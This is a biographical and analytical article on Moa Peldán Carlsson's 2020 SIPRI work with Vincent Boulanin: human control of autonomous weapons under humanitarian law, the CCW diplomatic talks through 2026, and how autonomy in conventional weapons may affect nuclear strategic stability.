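# Moa Peldán Carlsson and her work on military AI at SIPRI

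## Education, post at SIPRI and published record

Moa Peldán Carlsson is a Swedish researcher who worked on military uses of artificial intelligence (AI) at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in 2019 and 2020. She was a research assistant there and co-wrote four publications in 2020, which are the works people cite her for. They are a report on human control of autonomous weapons, which SIPRI produced with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC); a seminar paper on autonomy and nuclear stability; a report on AI and nuclear risk; and a section of SIPRI's yearbook about the diplomatic talks on autonomous weapons. Vincent Boulanin, a senior researcher at the institute, co-wrote all four, so she shares nearly every position published under her name with at least one other person.

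She studied politics and conflict, not engineering or law. Her SIPRI staff page, *Moa Peldán Carlsson*, says she has a bachelor's degree in political science from Uppsala University and also studied peace and conflict at Oslo and Akershus College of Applied Sciences and international security at Monash University in Melbourne. The page mentions a degree only from Uppsala and gives no dates. She studied South Asian perspectives on peace and conflict in India and Nepal, and global security, terrorism and gender in Australia. Her bachelor's thesis was about alternative paths to female empowerment in militarized societies. Before joining SIPRI, she was an intern at the Swedish national committee of UN Women, the United Nations body for gender equality, and ran her own graphic design and communications company. None of the studies or jobs listed involve weapons technology, so she probably began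 working on the subject at SIPRI.

The dates of her post come from a short author note. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), the report with the Red Cross, states that she "was a research assistant at SIPRI between 2019 and 2020". It was published in June 2020, but *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020), published the same month, still describes her in the present tense. She may have left around the middle of the year, with one note written before the other, but neither gives a month. She was certainly in post on 20 February 2020, when she gave a talk in Rio de Janeiro with a SIPRI e-mail address on her slides. SIPRI names no later employer, and the institutional record of her career stops in 2020.

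The descriptions of her subjects also differ slightly. The author note lists AI, cybersecurity and arms control, with gender and terrorism, and how they relate, as a further interest. The staff page adds autonomous weapons, robotics and securitization theory, which studies how an issue comes to be treated as a security threat. It is odd that the note leaves out autonomous weapons, given the subject of the report it appears in. Gender is in both descriptions but not in the titles of any of her 2020 publications.

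### The institute and Vincent Boulanin

SIPRI was founded in 1966. It is an independent international institute that uses open sources to study conflict, armaments, arms control and disarmament, as the EU Non-proliferation and Disarmament Consortium notes in *Stockholm International Peace Research Institute*. Its governing board takes no responsibility for the views in its publications. The authors are responsible for those views, and for the 2020 works all the authors, including the research assistant, share that responsibility.

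The part of the institute where she worked follows new technologies, assesses whether they are likely to help or harm international security, and proposes ways to govern them. SIPRI's *Emerging military and security technologies* lists AI, autonomy in weapon systems, 3D printing, space technology, biotechnology and cyberwarfare. In March 2019, for example, the institute published a report on how 3D printing, AI and robotics could make biological weapons easier to develop and produce.

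Some of the research behind her publications began before she arrived at SIPRI. The nuclear report concluded a two-year project that drew on regional workshops. SIPRI held the first two workshops in May and September 2018, and the last of the four took place in New York in May 2019. She therefore joined after other people had settled the project's questions and methods.

Vincent Boulanin came to SIPRI in 2014, the same year he finished a doctorate at the École des Hautes Études en Sciences Sociales in Paris. His dissertation was on the European arms industry's expansion into the security business, according to the European Science-Media Hub's *Scientist*. By 2019 he had written a survey of the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons (2016) and, with Maaike Verbruggen, *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017). He had also edited the first of three volumes of regional perspectives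 on AI and nuclear risk. He now directs SIPRI's programme on the governance of AI. According to his SIPRI profile, *Dr Vincent Boulanin*, he has briefed the UN Security Council and was appointed in 2024 as an expert to the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain.

His earlier publications affect how credit should be assigned. The Rio paper cites his 2017 study with Verbruggen when it argues that autonomy belongs to particular functions of a weapon, such as navigation or targeting, and not to the weapon as a whole. An idea in a text that lists Peldán Carlsson first can therefore predate her time at the institute.

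### Four joint works and the order of names

The report with the Red Cross (ICRC) is by Boulanin, Neil Davison, Netta Goussac and Peldán Carlsson. Davison advised the ICRC on weapons and disarmament, and Goussac was an international lawyer who moved from the ICRC to SIPRI in 2020. The names are in alphabetical order, so Peldán Carlsson's position at the end doesn't show how much she contributed.

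The nuclear report lists Boulanin, Lora Saalman, Petr Topychkanov, Fei Su and Peldán Carlsson, in an order that is not alphabetical. It runs from senior staff to a researcher and then a research assistant, and could reflect rank, the amount each person wrote, or both. Neither report shows who wrote which chapter. When SIPRI (2020) announced the Red Cross report to the press, it quoted Boulanin, Goussac and Davison but not Peldán Carlsson. That is weak evidence about her share of the writing, since institutions usually choose senior people to speak to journalists.

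The two shorter works, by contrast, list Peldán Carlsson first and Boulanin second. One is the paper on nuclear stability, which the Brazilian foreign ministry's Alexandre de Gusmão Foundation (FUNAG) printed in its *Rio Seminar on Autonomous Weapons Systems*. The other is the yearbook section, *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, which covers the diplomatic talks of 2019. This order is not alphabetical, and it puts the junior author before the senior one. The natural explanation is that she did most of the drafting, but this is an inference, because neither text describes a division of labour. Whoever drafts a paper also need not be the source of its ideas.

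She wrote only one item alone, the slides for the Rio talk, *Autonomous weapon systems and the impact on strategic stability* (Peldán Carlsson, 2020). The slides are brief speaking notes and cover much of the same material as the joint paper.

### Autonomous weapons, the law and the Geneva talks

SIPRI and the ICRC define an autonomous weapon system as any weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention once someone has activated it. One existing example is the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that flies over an area, searches for enemy radar signals and dives into a matching transmitter. The person who launches it chooses the area and the kind of target, but not the particular radar or the moment of the strike. A weapon does not need machine learning, or anything resembling human intelligence, to meet the definition.

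International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, governs these weapons as it governs all others. Three of its rules come up constantly in the debate:

- **Distinction:** the parties to a conflict must tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and may direct attacks only against combatants and military objectives.
- **Proportionality:** nobody may launch an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
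- **Precautions in attack:** those who plan and carry out an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and must call the attack off if the target turns out to be unlawful or the civilian harm disproportionate.

Civilians who take a direct part in the fighting lose their protection from attack while they do so. All three rules bind people, and a machine cannot break the law or be held responsible for breaking it. The legal difficulty with autonomous weapons is how a commander can obey the rules without knowing exactly what the weapon will hit, or when.

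States have discussed that difficulty since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. They held informal meetings for the first three years, and since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has led the talks in Geneva. States kept the group's mandate broad because they disagreed about what the problem was. International organizations and campaign groups can also take part. The group works by consensus, so a single delegation can keep a phrase out of a final report.

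The yearbook section covers what this process produced in 2019. The group was scheduled to meet for seven days, and its chair, Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia, added three days of informal sessions. The group took the ten "possible" guiding principles from 2018, dropped the word "possible" and added an eleventh, on interaction between humans and machines. The treaty's member states adopted all eleven that November.

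Several of the eleven principles concern law and responsibility. IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons. Humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, since accountability cannot pass to a machine. The interaction between human and machine should ensure that use is lawful, and the weapons must operate within a responsible chain of human command. States must also check whether international law would prohibit a new weapon. On the practical side, developers should guard against hacking, theft by terrorists and proliferation, and should assess risks during design and testing. States should also consider how the technology might help them comply with the law, and the technology should not be described in human terms. The last two principles protect peaceful uses of autonomous technology and name the CCW as an appropriate place for the talks.

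Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin report that, despite agreeing on eleven points, states still could not settle whether existing law was clear enough or whether autonomous weapons needed a new framework. Russia and the United States argued that the weapons could improve compliance, for instance by making strikes more precise. Others, including Brazil, Chile and Pakistan, expected the opposite. Many delegations put their hopes in national legal reviews of new weapons, but Austria objected that each state conducts these at its own discretion and that they therefore do little to build an international standard.

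The delegations struggled to define the subject of the talks. Most accepted that the discussion should focus on selecting and engaging targets, and that autonomy is a matter of degree. At a late-night session in August 2019, Russia repeatedly denied that autonomy was a key characteristic, arguing that many existing weapons already have it. India wanted the key characteristics to include the ability to learn or to redefine a mission independently, which Costa Rica and Peru found too narrow. A narrow definition could leave a weapon like the Harpy outside any new rules.

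States also disagreed about vocabulary. Most spoke of "human control", while the United States preferred "human judgement" and Australia described a "system of control" that runs from a weapon's design through training to its use. At American insistence, the group removed "human control" as a stand-alone phrase from its final report, over the protests of Brazil and others. The wording mattered because a duty to exercise judgement could end with the decision to launch, whereas control suggests some hold over what happens afterwards.

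The yearbook section says that "a consensus has emerged" among states that autonomy in weapons cannot be unlimited, which seems too strong. The Red Cross report makes the same claim in almost the same words but calls the consensus "emerging", which fits the evidence better. None of the eleven principles sets a limit on autonomy. They say that humans stay responsible, and a government could accept that while opposing every specific restriction. The near-identical wording also shows how hard it is to tell the authors' voices apart in these texts.

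The section is more cautious about politics, noting that states disagreed on the need for new regulation, and events the next year confirmed this. In the following yearbook's section, also titled *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, Bruun cites Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin on the earlier dispute over terminology and finds that it continued in 2020. The pandemic had cut the group's meetings short, Russia had stayed away from the only session held, and Bruun doubted whether the group could achieve anything beyond the eleven principles.

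## The 2020 report with the Red Cross on human control of weapons

The eleven principles of 2019 made humans responsible for autonomous weapons but did not specify what those humans had to do. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* was an attempt to fill that gap. SIPRI and the ICRC held a two-day workshop in Stockholm on 17 and 18 June 2019, and Boulanin and three co-authors wrote the report from its discussions and further research. The foreign ministries of the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland funded the project. SIPRI released a short film outlining the same argument in early 2020 and announced the report on 2 June.

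The acknowledgements list 29 speakers and participants, including Gjorgjinski, who chaired the Geneva talks in 2019. The workshop included fictional but realistic scenarios on land, in the air, and on and under the sea. The organisers varied the presence of civilians, the type of target, the sensors, the communication links and how long the weapon could loiter. The report concludes from the exercise that no single combination of controls suits every situation. It omits the scenarios and the participants' answers, so readers cannot check how the scenarios led to the answers. Three of the five peer reviewers had also been at the workshop.

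In its press release, SIPRI called the report the first of its kind to outline specific control measures, but its authors say that armed forces have used these kinds of control for decades. The ethics section is largely based on a 2018 ICRC report, and the account of existing weapons draws on a 2016 ICRC expert meeting and on Boulanin's 2017 study with Verbruggen. The newer part is the attempt to derive the controls from law, ethics and military practice together, and to say when they are sufficient.

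### An unknown target and three legal challenges

An autonomous weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a stored description, called a target profile. The user therefore does not know the exact target, time or place in advance, as with the Harpy. Boulanin and colleagues treat this as the core problem and identify three challenges it poses for IHL.

The report describes a "numbers challenge", which is that sensors supply measurements while the law requires value judgements. Proportionality is the clearest case, because there is no common unit for weighing damage to a school against the destruction of a radar. Software can help estimate the harm, but a person still has to decide whether it is too much.

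The context challenge is that a target's legal status can change after an autonomous weapon is programmed. A house full of enemy soldiers is a military objective, but it can stop being one when they leave. Under the law, a target's status depends on the circumstances at the moment of attack, whereas the weapon's programming reflects what people knew or assumed beforehand.

Predictability is also a challenge, since people can limit a weapon's effects only if they can foresee them. Even a weapon that follows fixed rules ("if x happens, do y") is hard to predict, because the consequences of y depend on the surroundings. If the weapon also adjusts its targeting through machine learning after activation, the user may not know what y will be.

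The extent of these duties depends partly on when an attack begins, and lawyers disagree about that. Some say it begins when the weapon detects or selects a target, which may happen when nobody is watching. Boulanin and colleagues date it from activation, because anyone in the area who fits the profile is in danger from then on, much as a mine endangers people before anyone steps on it. On their reading, a weapon's week-long search for targets is a single attack, and the duty to call it off if circumstances change lasts all week.

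### Ethical arguments and failures of supervision

The authors divide the ethical arguments into results-driven and process-driven ones, which philosophers would call consequentialist and deontological. A results-driven argument is about whether autonomous weapons put people, especially civilians, in more or less danger. The answer can vary by scenario and also depends on whose safety comes first, since an army may feel obliged to use such a weapon to protect its own soldiers.

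Process-driven arguments are about who decides to use lethal force. That person should intend it, have reasons for it and be able to answer for it, out of respect for the humanity of the person targeted. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, warned diplomats in 2016 that people would become "zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons". The authors add that a soldier can spare someone the law would allow them to shoot, whereas the weapon fires whenever the data match its target profile. They doubt that programming it to detect a white flag would replace that discretion.

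Taken strictly, the process-driven view would require a person to reason about every use of force. That would rule out nearly all autonomous weapons, except perhaps those aimed at missiles, rockets or drones with nobody aboard. The report acknowledges this implication but draws a milder conclusion, that weapons directed at people raise the most acute concerns and that ethics "may demand" further constraints on them.

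Armed forces have their own reasons to want control, because they need weapons that serve the plan and do not kill their own side. Human supervision is a limited safeguard because people are poor at supervising machines. When a system seems reliable, they stop checking it (over-trust, or automation bias). When it often raises false alarms, they may dismiss correct information (under-trust). The report's example is the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in July 1988. In an out-of-the-loop failure, a supervisor who has had little to do must suddenly take over and cannot work out in time what is happening.

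Boulanin and colleagues attribute two incidents with the American Patriot air defence system to this last problem. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. John Hawley, a specialist at the US Army Research Laboratory, recorded the commander in charge describing the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". But the categories overlap in practice. A British inquiry found that the system had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile, and a crew that accepts such a label is also trusting the machine too much.

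The authors recommend continuous training and displays that keep operators mentally engaged. They also want more than one person on the job, and cite a formula by the human–robot interaction researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke:

Nh = Nv + Np + 1

In the formula Nh = Nv + Np + 1, Nh is the number of people needed, Nv is the number of vehicles, Np is the number of payloads on them, such as cameras or weapons, and the extra person is a safety officer. One drone with one payload needs three people (1 + 1 + 1). Four drones with two payloads each need thirteen (4 + 8 + 1), and a swarm of a hundred drones with one payload each would need 201. An army that buys swarms to save personnel is unlikely to accept that ratio. The formula is more useful as a warning against giving one supervisor many machines. Murphy and Burke also caution against using too many people, because coordination suffers.

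### Three kinds of control

The report proposes addressing all of these problems by combining limits on the weapon's parameters, control over the environment, and human–machine interaction. The combination varies by case. Two examples built from the report's criteria are a ship's automatic defence against incoming missiles and a mobile weapon that searches for enemy vehicles near a town.

Limits on parameters cover what the weapon may strike, where, for how long and with what effect. Designers can add a fail-safe that makes the weapon switch off, return or destroy itself if it exceeds those limits. For the ship, these measures provide most of the control needed. A missile is inherently military, it has nobody inside, and its speed helps to distinguish it from civilian aircraft. The vehicle-hunting weapon is harder to restrict. Narrowing its target profile from vehicles to tanks would help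 a good deal, but a pickup truck can carry fighters in the morning and a family in the afternoon, with the same shape and heat signature. Limits on time and area become much more important, since the situation is more likely to change with every extra hour or kilometre.

Control over the environment means keeping civilians and friendly forces away from the weapon. A ship's crew can declare an exclusion zone, warn aircraft and vessels by radio, and watch on radar for any that ignore the warning. On land, forces can use fences, signs and voice warnings. These are likely to fail near a town, because residents have to move about and the enemy may interfere. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* cites landmines as a precedent. Armies marked and fenced minefields, but civilians kept dying, and in 1997 states agreed a treaty banning anti-personnel mines.

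Human–machine interaction includes supervising the weapon and being able to step in. The ship's crew may have only seconds, too little time to approve each shot, so they control the system mainly by switching it on when a threat appears and off when it has passed. The report accepts this if the other two kinds of control are stricter to compensate. The vehicle-hunting weapon would need someone watching throughout the search, with a video link good enough to show the surroundings and enough time to veto a strike. An enemy can jam the link, which is another reason for a fail-safe.

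A commander could instead require a person to approve every target the machine proposes. The report would then treat the weapon as remote-controlled, provided that the person deliberates before approving. If the person approves targets without deliberating, the report calls the weapon an autonomous one "masquerading" as remote-controlled. This seems one of the report's most useful points, because it prevents a government from meeting the standard by having operators press a button out of habit.

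*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* proposes a two-part test for whether the controls are enough. Users must have reasonable certainty about the weapon's effects in the specific environment, and they must exercise judgement and intent over the use of force in the specific attack. The ship's defence system should normally pass, because the commander knows it will hit a missile, though not which one, and has chosen to defend the ship against it. The vehicle-hunting weapon fails the first part if nobody is watching, because the commander cannot tell who will be beside the vehicle. It fails the second if the supervisor is too distracted or too late to affect the outcome. A commander who can neither clear the area nor keep the link open could have a person choose each vehicle, limit the search to a few minutes over a known military column, or not use the weapon.

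The report does not specify how much certainty is reasonable. This is consistent with its position that such judgements cannot be reduced to numbers, but two armies could therefore apply the test to the same weapon in good faith and disagree.

### Limits from technology or from law

The experts at the workshop disagreed about what limits autonomy in weapons. Some held that technology is the only limit, so as weapons become more sophisticated, armies can give them more tasks and users need to control them less during an attack. The report cites the military lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher for this approach. Others, including the legal scholar Maya Brehm, find the limits in IHL, which requires the people who plan and carry out attacks to make judgements in context, however advanced the weapon is.

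Both camps accept that, at a minimum, users should apply all three kinds of control. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that the two approaches are "not wholly incompatible", which is true of the weapons they considered. The agreement may not last, because those who trust in technology see the controls as making up for defects that engineers may eventually fix, and each improvement weakens their reason for accepting the controls. Boulanin and colleagues lean towards the legal view and advise states to write rules on human duties, "not on technological fixes".

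To illustrate what computers could not do, the report used a photograph that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had discussed in a 2012 blog post. It shows President Barack Obama pressing his foot on the scales while another man weighs himself and onlookers laugh. Karpathy argued that a computer might detect the smiles but could not tell why people were smiling. The example was already eight years old when the report came out, and general-purpose AI models can now explain a joke like this from the picture alone.

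Some of the report's conclusions depend on such claims. The authors argued that weapons without direct supervision were safe and reliable only in predictable or controllable surroundings, partly because machines could not recognise intent or context. That conclusion now needs newer evidence, although explaining a clear photograph is easier than identifying a camouflaged vehicle through smoke while an enemy tries to deceive the sensors. If a weapon could reliably recognise a school bus and call off its attack, the results-driven argument might even support using it.

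The legal argument depends much less on how advanced the technology is. However well a weapon recognises objects, the person who activates it still does not know what it will encounter, and nobody can hold the weapon responsible afterwards. The worry about predictability may even have grown, because machine vision improved through large machine-learning models, and the report describes machine learning as especially hard to predict and explain. The report's case for human control therefore holds up better where it relies on law and responsibility than where it relies on the weaknesses of machines.

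### The recommendations and the talks after 2020

The report ends with five recommendations to governments. Governments should work out how human control applies in practice, and use the three kinds of control as the basis for any international limits. They should clarify where international humanitarian law already restricts autonomous weapons and where it leaves gaps. Any new rules should build on existing law and military practice and avoid technical detail that would soon become outdated. Governments should also consider human control from the first studies of a new weapon to its purchase. The report leaves open whether the limits should be binding rules, standards or best practices.

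Boulanin and Goussac addressed the question of existing law in a 2021 SIPRI report with Laura Bruun. Peldán Carlsson was not an author. The ICRC went further in May 2021 and called for new binding rules. It wanted states to ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people, and to regulate the rest. Its proposed regulations closely match the 2020 list: limits on types of target, duration, area and scale, use only where civilians are absent, and human supervision with the ability to intervene and deactivate the weapon.

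The group of experts at the Geneva talks included some of the same measures in its 2023 report. It said that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target and the duration, geographical scope and scale of an operation, and train operators. It is hard to say how much the SIPRI report contributed to this, because the ICRC had been presenting its ideas on human control at the talks since before 2020. Davison represented the ICRC there.

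The main dispute became whether any limits would be binding. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting treaty negotiations, and that August the ICRC (2026) published a working paper on what a binding instrument should contain. Before the existing treaty's review conference in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Halfway through the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The existing treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus.

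*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and is openly disappointed. At the start of the week, the proposal was for a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday night, it was for an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". Russia reportedly still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed. Early on Saturday 21 November, the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", a task that ABC News reports should be complete by 2028. Løvold holds both Russia and the United States responsible, and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the weaker text to their opposition.

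The conference therefore extended the talks without deciding whether their result will be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" while conceding that it might fall short. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument.

In 2020 Boulanin and colleagues advised states to focus on how human control works in practice. That advice was sensible while governments were still arguing over what "human control" meant, but it offered no way to overcome opposition from governments that do not want binding rules. The ICRC has meanwhile kept pressing for a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people, the point on which the 2020 report was mildest. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, argued for such a ban twelve days after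 the conference.

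## The 2020 Rio talk and paper on autonomy and nuclear stability

In Rio de Janeiro on 20 February 2020, Peldán Carlsson spoke about the danger that autonomy in conventional weapons could make nuclear war more likely. The Geneva talks, by contrast, are about the harm autonomous weapons could do to people in war. The Rio talk and the accompanying paper are the works most closely tied to her, although the paper draws on SIPRI's wider project on AI and nuclear risk.

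Brazil's foreign ministry and navy held the seminar at the Naval War College to help delegations prepare for that year's talks. Janis Karklins, the Latvian ambassador who chaired the group of experts in 2020, spoke at the opening. Geyer and Acheson (2020) report in *Urgency of dealing with autonomous weapons is highlighted in Germany’s online forum* that Germany held an online forum with a similar purpose in April, when the pandemic had already put the schedule in doubt.

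Peldán Carlsson spoke on the last of three panels, which covered strategy and military affairs. The other speakers were Karl Chang, a lawyer at the US Department of Defense; Roberto Gallo, president of Brazil's defence industry association; Chen Yongcan, China's deputy consul general; and Alfredo Muradas, a Brazilian vice-admiral. The moderator introduced her as "Dr.", although her SIPRI profile mentions no doctorate. Chang removed references to other speakers' remarks from his printed text under the seminar's confidentiality rule, so it isn't clear from FUNAG's book whether he responded to her.

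### Confidence in a second strike

Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin begin by arguing that the debate on autonomous weapons had overlooked strategic stability. They attribute this to the debate taking place in the CCW, which deals with the humanitarian effects of conventional weapons in armed conflict. The physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer had already made the same complaint in their 2017 article *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, which the Rio paper cites.

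The paper uses the term "autonomy in weapon systems" because, like Boulanin's 2017 study with Verbruggen, it ties autonomy to particular functions. The wording matters for the nuclear argument because functions other than firing weapons can also affect deterrence. Examples include following a submarine with an unarmed drone and using a program to search satellite images for missile launchers.

Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin use "strategic stability" in its narrow Cold War sense, while some writers use it for any peaceful relationship between nuclear-armed states. The narrow sense has two parts. Under crisis stability, no country has an incentive to launch a first nuclear strike, and under arms race stability, none has an incentive to build up its nuclear forces. Both depend on second-strike capability. A country that is sure it could retaliate after a nuclear attack can wait in a crisis, and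 its enemy has little to gain by striking first. If it loses this confidence, it has a reason to fire before its weapons are destroyed, or to build more so that some survive. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin can therefore assess any new technology by asking whether it makes countries more or less sure that they could retaliate.

To answer it, they use a distinction from a 2016 study by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. Autonomy "at rest" is software that acts only within computer systems, such as planning tools and cyber defences. Autonomy "in motion" acts on the physical world, such as by steering a vehicle or recognising a target. Nuclear forces would use autonomy at rest for early warning, intelligence analysis, and command and control, and autonomous vehicles to collect intelligence and deliver weapons.

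Machine learning is good at finding patterns in large amounts of data, so it could help early-warning systems detect an attack sooner and command networks resist hackers better. Drones could search places that crewed and remote-controlled vehicles can hardly reach, such as the deep sea. Missiles could manoeuvre more, and air defences could recognise targets faster. A country with these tools should feel more confident in its deterrent.

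Its rival may feel less confident for the same reasons. Sensors that give one side better warning can also find the other side's mobile launchers, and better missile defences can stop the few missiles that survive a first strike. The authors see the growing difficulty of hiding and protecting a country's nuclear forces as the central source of insecurity.

### Entanglement and the reactions to it

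The danger reaches beyond nuclear weapons because of entanglement, the growing overlap of conventional and nuclear forces. SIPRI (2025), in a paper by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer, gives some examples. American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, so an enemy that disables one in a conventional war also weakens the warning of a nuclear strike. Russia's Iskander system can launch missiles with either kind of warhead. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin are mainly concerned with conventional weapons that become good enough to threaten nuclear forces. (Their footnote credits the main article on entanglement to Alexei Arbatov. James Acton wrote it, as the nuclear report correctly records.)

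A country that fears such weapons could respond in several ways, and the paper lists them roughly from the familiar to the extreme:

- It could threaten to answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons.
- It could join a race for military AI and, for fear of falling behind, field systems that are not ready.
- It could expand its nuclear arsenal to make up for weakness in AI and conventional arms. Russian analysts had already discussed this as a reply to the Third Offset Strategy, the American plan to keep a military lead through AI and robotics.
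- It could drop a no-first-use policy, under which a state promises to use nuclear weapons only in reply to a nuclear attack.
- It could put its nuclear forces on higher alert, which leaves less time to find out that a warning is false.
- It could automate part of its nuclear command, so that retaliation would follow even if its leaders were dead.

The authors thought automated launch was unlikely because a failure would be disastrous, but they did not rule it out, since the Soviet Union had explored the idea.

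The evidence for these reactions is uneven. The paper claims that the United States and Russia were more willing to answer conventional attacks with nuclear weapons, but it cites Altmann and Sauer, who don't discuss this. Later events support the claim better. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine puts more emphasis on attacks from air and space and explicitly includes drones, which SIPRI links to drone incursions during the war in Ukraine. Chernavskikh and Palayer also think that worry about advanced American conventional weapons is probably one factor in China's nuclear build-up. In both cases, autonomy is hard to separate from other causes. A remotely controlled drone can also reach a bomber base, and China is worried about American conventional forces in general, which are only expected to become more autonomous.

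### Drones and missile submarines

According to the paper, autonomous technology could affect nuclear stability even if it doesn't work, because the perception of capabilities matters in strategy as much as the capabilities themselves, if not more. Autonomy is especially easy to misjudge because most of it is software. Spies can count missile silos, but as Altmann and Sauer point out, an autonomous weapon may look exactly like a remote-controlled one, and the only difference may be a checkbox on a screen.

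Suppose a country has four submarines armed with nuclear missiles, all based at a port behind a narrow strait. A rival announces drones that can find submarines, and some of them appear near the strait. The country cannot inspect the drones' software, so its commanders assume they work as announced. They order more submarines, and the rival builds more drones. In a crisis, the commanders send all four submarines to sea at once to get them past the drones, and the rival thinks they are preparing to attack. If the commanders then come to believe that drones are following the submarines, they have a reason to fire the missiles before they lose them. Each of these steps would make sense to the people taking it even if the drones were useless.

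According to the nuclear report by Boulanin and colleagues, naval experts view the idea that such drones could leave submarines with no hiding places in the ocean with "extreme scepticism", because seawater muffles and distorts the signals that sensors need. Drones could more plausibly watch a strait that submarines have to pass through. Following a submarine afterwards would be harder, since crews have procedures for evading pursuers. Countries with few submarines and predictable routes, such as China, France, India or the United Kingdom, would have the most cause for concern. Chernavskikh and Palayer reach a similar view of nuclear forces in general, arguing that those of technologically advanced states should stay survivable in the near term, while smaller forces may become more vulnerable.

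The imaginary country would probably be wrong to fear for its boats in the open ocean, but it might be right to worry about the strait. The Rio paper doesn't separate mistaken fears from justified ones. This matters for its proposals because accurate information would ease the country's fear about the open ocean but confirm its fear about the strait.

### Escalation in the slides

Peldán Carlsson's slides add a few points that the paper lacks. They divide escalation into three types, which the 2025 SIPRI paper defined in full. Accidental escalation results from a mistake or an unauthorised act, and the slides link it to shorter decision times, brittle systems and machines whose workings people do not understand. Inadvertent escalation happens when a state takes an action that it does not expect to escalate the conflict, usually by crossing a line that the other side had drawn. The slides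 attribute this to perception. For deliberate escalation, the slide lists only "AI generated information", which presumably means that false or misleading material could persuade a leader to escalate.

All three could happen at the strait. A drone might malfunction and ram a submarine. The rival might mistake a nuclear-armed submarine for an ordinary attack submarine and sink it, destroying part of the country's nuclear deterrent. Or a leader might order a launch after seeing a forged report that the fleet was about to be destroyed.

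The slides also list two stabilising effects, under a heading in brackets. Autonomy might leave states better prepared for a crisis, and it might support "mutual vulnerability", in which each side can still retaliate against the other. A weaker state could restore mutual vulnerability by using autonomy to protect its missiles. The paper says that autonomy could strengthen a state's own deterrent, but not that this might make the relationship between two states safer.

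A slide near the end of the talk says that autonomy alone "is not enough to trigger escalation" and that there are other key factors, but does not name them. The nuclear report, published four months later, reaches the same conclusion and names geopolitical tension, poor communication and unclear signalling of intentions. The Rio paper would have been better with this important qualification, since someone who read only the paper could take each reaction for a direct effect of the technology. The war in Ukraine offers some support for the conclusion. Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian bomber bases and an early-warning radar, which is close to the case the authors feared, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons.

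### A role for the Geneva talks

Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin concede that strategic stability is outside the mandate of the CCW's group of experts, but argue that the group's ordinary work could still reduce the danger. Its discussions could correct misconceptions about the technology, so that states do not overestimate each other and base nuclear policy on that mistake. States could be more open about their safety and reliability standards, which might slow the rush to field immature systems. The group's decisions about human control could also be used to set limits on AI in nuclear command.

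The suggestion about safety standards had some support in the room. Chang wanted the group to compile good practices for legal reviews of weapons and to work on risk assessment, and said the United States would gladly submit its own practice on human–machine interaction. But Thomas Hajnoczi, the Austrian foreign ministry's head of disarmament, told an earlier panel that states seldom share the results of their weapons reviews because of military secrecy. Nuclear forces are even more secret, and a country that relies on its rival's uncertainty may not want to correct the rival's misconceptions.

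The idea about nuclear command has turned out half right, because governments did want such limits but set them outside the CCW. By mid-2025, just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states had said explicitly that they would keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. France, the United Kingdom and the United States did so in 2022 in a paper for the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and China did when Xi Jinping met Joe Biden in November 2024. The group's work might not have transferred easily anyway, because limits on a weapon's targets, area and duration do little to help an officer who has minutes to decide whether a warning is real.

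Brazil, the host, addressed the strategic theme in a working paper that August. It proposed a network of officials who would exchange doctrines and policies to build confidence and prevent escalation, but did not mention nuclear deterrence. In a second paper, Brazil urged the group to adopt the definition of autonomous weapons from SIPRI's report with the Red Cross. That report therefore influenced Brazil's position more clearly than the Rio paper did.

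### American, Chinese and academic views

Chang did not discuss nuclear deterrence either. But his argument that autonomy can give soldiers more time challenges Peldán Carlsson's slides, which list the speed of warfare among the destabilising effects. His example was automatic guns that shoot down incoming rockets and mortar shells, so that troops under fire can check for civilians before shooting back. The argument is a good one for a base under attack, but it does not apply to nuclear forces, where one side's better missile defence gives the other reason to doubt that its own second strike would work.

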